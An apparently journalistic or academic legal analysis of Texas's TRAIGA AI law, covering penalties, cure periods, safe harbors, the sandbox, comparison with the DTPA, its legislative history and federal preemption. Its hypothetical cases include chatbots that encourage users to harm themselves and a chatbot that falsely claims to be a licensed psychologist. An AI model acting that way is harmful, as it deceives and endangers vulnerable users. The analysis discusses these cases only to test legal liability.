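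If the office decides that a company has violated the act, it must notify the company in writing, name the provisions at issue, and wait 60 days before suing. It can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and states in writing that it has done so, documented the fix, and changed its policies to prevent a repeat. The act doesn't require the office to publish the notice, so a company could receive one and comply without the public hearing about it.

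A company that does not cure a violation faces a civil penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 if the violation is curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if it is not. The lower range also applies to a company that breaks its written statement. For a continued violation, the penalty is $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The legislature didn't define "curable", even though the penalty depends heavily on it. If a chatbot encouraged suicide and someone died, for example, it is unclear whether retraining the chatbot would cure the violation.

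The attorney general can also seek an injunction and legal costs. After a court finds a violation, the office can recommend that a licensing agency take further action against a licensed professional or business. The agency can suspend or revoke the license and impose a penalty of up to $100,000. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and private people cannot sue under it.

### The defenses

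TRAIGA presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, but the state can rebut that presumption. The presumption's effect is unclear because none of the bans mentions reasonable care. It is probably left over from an earlier, stricter bill.

The safe harbors are more important. A defendant isn't liable if another person used its system in a forbidden way. It also isn't liable if it discovered the violation through outside feedback, testing such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), or following state agency guidelines. An internal review counts too, but only if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the generative AI profile from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. That condition applies only to internal reviews.

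This encourages companies to look for problems, which seems wise, since a company that fears liability for what it finds may stop looking. But the final text protects a company that "discovers" a violation without requiring it to fix the problem. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as Representative Giovanni Capriglione first introduced it, required both discovery and a fix. The feedback clause is also loose. It covers feedback from any "person who believes a violation has occurred", which, read literally, could include the attorney general. A court would probably reject that reading, because every notice of violation the attorney general sent would then give the company a defense.

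The idea of discovering a violation is also odd when the violation must be intentional, because people already know what they did on purpose. The safe harbor makes the most sense for a large company whose executives learn what a few employees have built.

### The sandbox

TRAIGA also created a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licenses or registrations normally required. The Texas Department of Information Resources runs it and can extend a test for good cause. An applicant needs approval from the department and any agency that would otherwise regulate the business. Once approved, it must report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback.

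The act doesn't list the laws the program can suspend. It refers to "certain laws and regulations related to the testing", and the focus on licensing agencies suggests that these are mostly the agencies' rules. During a test, the state can't punish a participant for breaking a waived rule. The bans and disclosure duties in Chapter 552 always apply, and Texas cannot waive federal law. The act doesn't explicitly protect the DTPA in the same way, but waiving the general ban on deception would be hard to justify as part of a licensing program. Chambers reported that, as of May 2026, the department had not publicized a standard application portal.

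### TRAIGA beside the DTPA

Under the DTPA, the state has to show that a company did something false, misleading or deceptive in trade, but not that the company meant to. Under TRAIGA, it usually has to prove intent, but it doesn't need a false statement or a sale. A company that built a bot to talk people into suicide would violate TRAIGA even if it advertised the bot honestly. TRAIGA also covers government agencies that sell nothing.

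The procedures differ just as much. Before a DTPA suit, a company normally gets seven days' warning but no right to cure. The TDPSA falls between the DTPA and TRAIGA, giving companies 30 days to cure. Its penalty is up to $7,500 for each uncured violation, according to Crowell & Moring. Consumers can bring their own suits under the DTPA but not under TRAIGA.

The table compares the two penalties for conduct that breaks both laws, assuming that a court counts 100 violations.

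| What happens | TRAIGA | DTPA |
|---|---|---|
| The company cures within 60 days | $0 | Up to $1 million |
| The violations are curable, but it doesn't cure them | $1 million to $1.2 million | Up to $1 million |
| The violations are uncurable | $8 million to $20 million | Up to $1 million |
| All 100 continue for 30 days | $6 million to $120 million in daily penalties | Up to $1 million, unless the court counts new violations |

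The daily figures assume that the court counts each violation as a separate continuing violation. If the court found a single continuing practice instead, the penalty for 30 days would be between $60,000 and $1.2 million. TRAIGA also sets minimum penalties, while the DTPA lets a court award a token amount.

The state can choose between the laws, since TRAIGA does not displace the DTPA. The DTPA's remedies are additional to those in other statutes, with a limit on double recovery for the same act. But unlike a SCOPE Act violation, a TRAIGA violation isn't automatically a deceptive practice, so the state would still have to prove deception under the DTPA.

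A company that had cured a TRAIGA violation might object to a later DTPA suit over the same conduct, because the cure provision bars "an action against the person" without specifying an action under TRAIGA. It seems more natural to read the provision as barring only TRAIGA actions, since it is part of TRAIGA's enforcement procedure. The state could also avoid the argument by relying on the DTPA from the start.

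### Three cases

A vendor that overstates its software's accuracy to 100 hospitals would owe nothing under TRAIGA, which has no rule on accuracy claims. Under the DTPA, it could owe up to $1 million, even if it corrected the advertisement at once. Capriglione's original bill would have barred AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices, but the legislature dropped that ban. The ban would have fit this case poorly anyway, because the vendor, not the software, made the claim.

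Suppose a company's chatbot tells 100 users that it is a licensed psychologist. TRAIGA's health care disclosure rule applies to care from licensed providers, so a real psychologist who uses AI must tell patients, but this company has no such duty. None of TRAIGA's bans applies either, unless the bot also does something they forbid, so the company would again owe nothing under the act. The DTPA bans claiming that "a person" has a status he or she lacks, but it defines a person as an individual or an organization, which excludes software. The state would have a stronger case under the DTPA's ban on claiming that a service has an approval or characteristic it lacks. If a court held the company responsible for the bot's claims, the company could owe up to $1 million.

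The hardest case is a chatbot that encourages 100 users to harm themselves, although its maker never wanted that. TRAIGA names this harm, but the maker owes no penalty because it did not intentionally aim to cause it. The state would have a stronger argument if the company had read the complaints and left the chatbot unchanged, because courts sometimes treat a result as intended when a person knows it is virtually certain to follow. But the law's word "aims" suggests a purpose, and the company could answer that its purpose was to keep users engaged. If the state did prove intent and the court found 100 uncurable violations, the penalty would be $8 million to $20 million.

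Under the DTPA, this third case depends on what the company told the public. If it advertised the bot as safe, it could owe up to $1 million. If it warned users plainly that the bot sometimes encourages self-harm, the state would have a weak case under both laws. The families could still sue for negligence.

### Use of the act since January 2026

The legislature gave the attorney general until September 1, 2026, to put the complaint form online, but the form may have opened earlier. A development copy of the Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* directs complaints about AI systems to the office's privacy form, but it gives no opening date and does not mention TRAIGA. The form may also serve another 2025 law, which requires the attorney general to take complaints about AI and pass them to the Department of Information Resources. Counsel Stack's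 *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026) reproduces that law.

Chambers reported in May 2026 that the state had brought no enforcement action under TRAIGA. No notice of violation, investigative demand or lawsuit under the act had become public by early December.

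## Why did Texas legislate when its attorney general was already acting?

The legislature and the attorney general can each act without the other's permission. Legislators write the state's laws, and the attorney general, whom voters elect statewide, decides which cases to bring under them. Legislators were also planning an AI law before Paxton had done much about AI.

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, sought views from companies, consumer groups and academics in January 2024 and received 47 responses. On May 14 he presented a framework, in slides published as the Texas House of Representatives' *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (2024). Paxton announced his privacy and technology team three weeks later, and the Pieces settlement followed in September. Capriglione therefore began his work when there was hardly any AI enforcement for him to find inadequate.

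He gave other reasons in his slides. Clear rules would bring investment, and the threats from AI were too serious to handle piecemeal. Without a comprehensive bill, smaller bills and local rules would create a patchwork. He also thought the federal government "cannot and will not act". The slides list both the attorney general and an AI commission under the heading of a single enforcer, so he may not yet have chosen Paxton's office for that role.

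### From a broad bill to a narrow one

Capriglione's 2024 draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act focused on "high-risk" systems, meaning those that contribute to important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by these systems, and to report any discrimination within ten days of discovering it. Consumers could have sued to stop a company from using AI in a forbidden way, but not for damages.

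He filed a somewhat softer version, House Bill 1709, in December 2024. The bill counted a system as high-risk only if it weighed more heavily in a decision than any other factor. An employer that gave an AI score 30% of the weight and an interview 40% would have been exempt from the bill's duties. Covered companies would still have had to assess their systems every year, keep a risk management policy, and tell consumers which factors a system would use to decide about them.

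House Bill 149, which he filed in March 2025 and which became TRAIGA, dropped nearly all of this.

| | 2024 draft | House Bill 1709 | House Bill 149 as filed | Enacted act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Unlawful treatment or impact | Unlawful discrimination, with no mention of intent | Intent required | Intent required |
| Duty of reasonable care | For high-risk systems | For high-risk systems | None | None |
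| Impact assessments | Twice a year | Once a year | None | None |
| Companies must tell consumers about AI | For high-risk systems | For high-risk systems | No | Health care providers only |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |

The act presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, a provision kept from the 2024 draft. Under that draft, a company qualified for the presumption by carrying out its duties, which the legislature later removed.

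As filed, House Bill 149 still let people appeal an AI decision that harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights, and demand an explanation of it, according to the Texas Legislature's text. The version the House passed on April 23 omitted that right. It also omitted a ban on using AI to discriminate against political viewpoints, which would have stopped online platforms from using AI to remove people for their political speech. The House replaced the ban with a much weaker rule against systems whose sole intent is to infringe constitutional rights.

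The Senate committee made smaller changes, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the committee's version. It required health care providers to disclose their use of AI, protected banks that follow banking law, and cut the new advisory council from ten members to seven. A company that fixed a violation no longer had to tell the consumer who had complained. The committee also changed the state's older biometric law to exempt AI used to investigate crime or prevent fraud.

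The committee approved the bill 11–0. The House accepted the Senate's changes 121–17 on May 30, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149*, and Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22, 2025.

### Who wanted a narrower bill?

Business groups had asked for several of the features that survived. According to Capriglione's slides, the people and groups who answered his request agreed that consumers should not be able to sue, that one agency should handle enforcement, and that no agency should write further rules. At an April 2024 hearing, Renzo Soto of TechNet, an association of technology executives, argued for limiting restrictions to high-risk uses and relying on existing law against malicious actors, according to the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024).

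That doesn't fully explain the cuts, since House Bill 1709 did concentrate on high-risk uses. Business opposition to the cost of the bill's assessments and reports is the most likely reason Capriglione removed them. A Republican administration hostile to AI regulation also returned to office in January 2025, which may have made such a bill harder to pass. But the hearings on House Bill 149 came after Capriglione had removed the duties, so their witness lists can't show who persuaded him.

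The witness lists show that little opposition to the bill remained. The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency's *Witness List* (2025) includes only one opponent, Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. TechNet and the Texas Association of Business took no side. The Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce's *Witness List* (2025) shows no opponents at the May 1 meeting. One witness who took no side there represented Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police. The committee then added the exemption for investigating crime. The timing suggests that Clearview may have asked for the change, but doesn't prove it.

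The Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce's *Interim Report to the 89th Legislature* (2024) recommended bias audits, with public results, for AI in health care, finance, employment and insurance, and a right to have a human review an AI decision. The bill that the committee approved five months later, in May, contained neither measure. Nathan Johnson, the incoming attorney general, was a member of the committee at the time of the report.

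### What Paxton's office said

Paxton's office played a small public part. The Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce reported that, at its August 2024 hearing, the office described its work on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and on deceptive business practices. Nobody from the office appears on the House list for March 2025. Esther Chavez, an assistant attorney general, registered as neutral at the Senate hearing in May but did not testify. State agencies often stay neutral on bills, so her neutrality is little evidence of what Paxton wanted, but there is no sign that he asked for the law.

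The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) reports that the attorney general's office asked for twelve more employees and $4 million a year for outside experts such as machine learning engineers to carry out the law. With new software and contractors, the office's estimated costs came to about $9.7 million in the first year, before employee benefits. Agencies have an incentive to estimate high, but the figures suggest that the office did not expect to handle complicated AI cases with its existing staff, a problem the legislature could have fixed with more funding and without passing a new law.

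### Did the act fill gaps?

One explanation for the act is that deception law does not cover some important harms. For example, the DTPA does not stop a city from scoring its residents, and a company can discriminate without deceiving anyone.

This describes parts of the act well, but it explains less well why Capriglione started. His 2024 slides excluded government from the framework and left that subject to a separate council. His first draft banned social scoring by anyone, while the final act bans it only by government. The act therefore emphasizes government partly because legislators removed rules for companies.

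The official statement of purpose in the Texas Legislature's analysis also fits the act badly. It concerns harm that AI causes "inadvertently", but most of the act's bans on private companies require intent. At the April 2024 hearing, Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports gave the example of a Twitter photo-cropping tool that favored lighter-skinned people, although nobody had meant it to. Unlike TRAIGA, House Bill 1709 would have addressed that kind of problem in hiring or lending, by requiring companies to look for it.

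The safe harbors, sandbox reports and advisory council may help prevent accidents, but they only indirectly address what the legislature presented as the main problem.

### Predictable limits for companies

The record better supports the idea that Capriglione wanted to make regulation predictable for companies. His slide on why Texas needed a framework listed certainty for investors first. The same slides proposed a single enforcer, a sandbox, a ban on local rules, and at least 30 days to fix a violation. All of these survived while the duties on high-risk systems were added and later dropped, and the time to fix a violation doubled to 60 days. In April 2025 he told NY1 (2025) that the bill had been a "delicate balancing act" between innovation and risk.

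The act's ban on local AI rules protects companies from local regulation, which the attorney general could not do by limiting his own enforcement. A Texas city can't, for example, adopt its own version of New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Dallas and San Antonio still registered in support of the bill, perhaps because they had no plans to regulate AI and preferred a state standard.

But the act makes only its own enforcement predictable, because the state can still sue under the DTPA without giving a company time to cure. To protect AI companies from surprise lawsuits in general, legislators would have had to amend the DTPA as well.

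### A milder alternative to Colorado's law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in May 2024. It requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the systems' effects, and give people notice and a chance to appeal. Capriglione evidently used its text as a model, since the central duty in House Bill 1709, to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", repeats Colorado's language.

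Texas began with a bill similar to Colorado's law and in places stricter. Capriglione's first draft required assessments twice a year, while Colorado's law requires them annually. The Texas bill became milder than Colorado's law only in March 2025. The contrast then probably helped him win support for the bill, because a Republican legislator could present it as a way to regulate AI without Colorado's paperwork.

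Colorado's law can catch a biased hiring tool before anyone complains, but it also makes an honest company with a harmless tool pay for assessments. The Texas act spares that company the expense but will probably miss the biased tool unless someone finds evidence of intent. Colorado's legislators had doubts about their own law and in August 2025 postponed it from February to June 2026, and the Texas act took effect first.

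### The case against a new statute

A skeptic could argue that Texas already had the laws it needed. Much of what TRAIGA forbids was already illegal, and Paxton used older statutes against Pieces and OpenAI but has not publicly enforced the new one. The Legislative Budget Board estimated that the act would cost the state almost $25 million over two years.

The Texas Civil Justice League, a business group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, made a version of this argument in May 2025. It said that employers, utilities and manufacturers already answer to many regulators, and that new penalties would add to their insurance and legal costs. It also warned that a Texas hospital might have to pay for a fault in software from a foreign developer that the state's courts couldn't reach. Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* describes similar objections. That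 group advised legislators to vote no unless they substantially amended the bill.

The intent requirements partly address this. A hospital that unknowingly buys faulty software hasn't intended any harm, so it has little to fear from the bans, and the cure period protects it further. The objection about duplication is harder to answer. Legislators who thought the DTPA had gaps could have amended it. Brookman had suggested strengthening consumer law to cover deceptive uses of AI explicitly. A short amendment making companies responsible when their chatbots claim to be licensed therapists would have settled a question that TRAIGA leaves open.

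### The case against relying on lawsuits

The DTPA prohibits companies from deceiving people, but it doesn't specify how the maker of a hospital tool should measure errors or how many are too many. Pieces learned the state's view of its advertising when Paxton's office took action against it. The settlement bound only Pieces, and no judge explained what the law required, so other vendors had to guess which of the promises applied to their own products. Deception law also discourages vendors from publishing error rates, because a vendor that publishes none is safer from a suit than one that publishes a questionable figure, even if its product is worse.

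This argument supports some kind of statute, but it supports House Bill 1709 better than the one Texas passed. TRAIGA gives companies more warning than the DTPA does and lists forbidden purposes, but it sets no standard for accuracy, testing or bias, and it gives the attorney general no power to set one by rule. TCJL predicted that the result would be "just one-off lawsuits aimed at picking off the villain of the week." It wanted an agency to write clear rules with businesses and punish those that broke them.

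That is an unusual request from a group that defends businesses, and it conflicts with the view of those who answered Capriglione in 2024, who agreed that there should be no rulemaking. Without an agency to write rules, the details come from whichever cases an elected attorney general chooses to bring, though companies can reasonably worry that an agency would write too many. The complaint about lawsuits under the DTPA also applies to TRAIGA, which improved the notice that companies get far more than it improved the rules.

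### Abbott's signature and the federal threat

Texas may also have wanted to establish a position before Congress could stop it. In May 2025, Republicans in the U.S. House added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the federal budget bill. The Texas House had already passed Capriglione's bill by then, so the moratorium can't explain why he wrote it, but it did affect how Abbott signed the bill.

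In his signing statement, which accompanies the Texas Legislature's text of the act, Abbott described the moratorium and warned that Texas could lose substantial federal funds by ignoring it. He wrote that he was signing "because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say", probably meaning that signing carried little risk. If the moratorium failed, Texas would have its law, and if it passed, he would tell state agencies to do whatever was necessary to keep the money.

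That promise had a weak point, because the attorney general doesn't take orders from the governor. Abbott could have directed the department that runs the sandbox, but he could only have asked Paxton not to sue.

The U.S. Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, 2025. President Trump then turned to an executive order in December 2025, in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. TRAIGA took effect three weeks after Trump's order and was still in force in December 2026. The order also did not stop states from suing OpenAI.

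Whether Texas could keep enforcing its laws under a federal preemption statute would depend on that statute's wording. The 2025 House moratorium exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions. The DTPA would have had a good chance of surviving under that exemption, because it applies to car dealers as well as chatbots. TRAIGA's bans apply specifically to AI, so most would probably have become unenforceable. The sandbox might have survived, since the moratorium also exempted laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy.

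Even a general law could be preempted if a court used it to impose special duties on AI. An order telling OpenAI to stop making false claims would resemble the orders courts give other advertisers. Requiring an outside evaluator to approve each new OpenAI model, as Texas wants, would look much more like AI regulation, and a preemption law with the 2025 wording would give OpenAI a strong argument against it.
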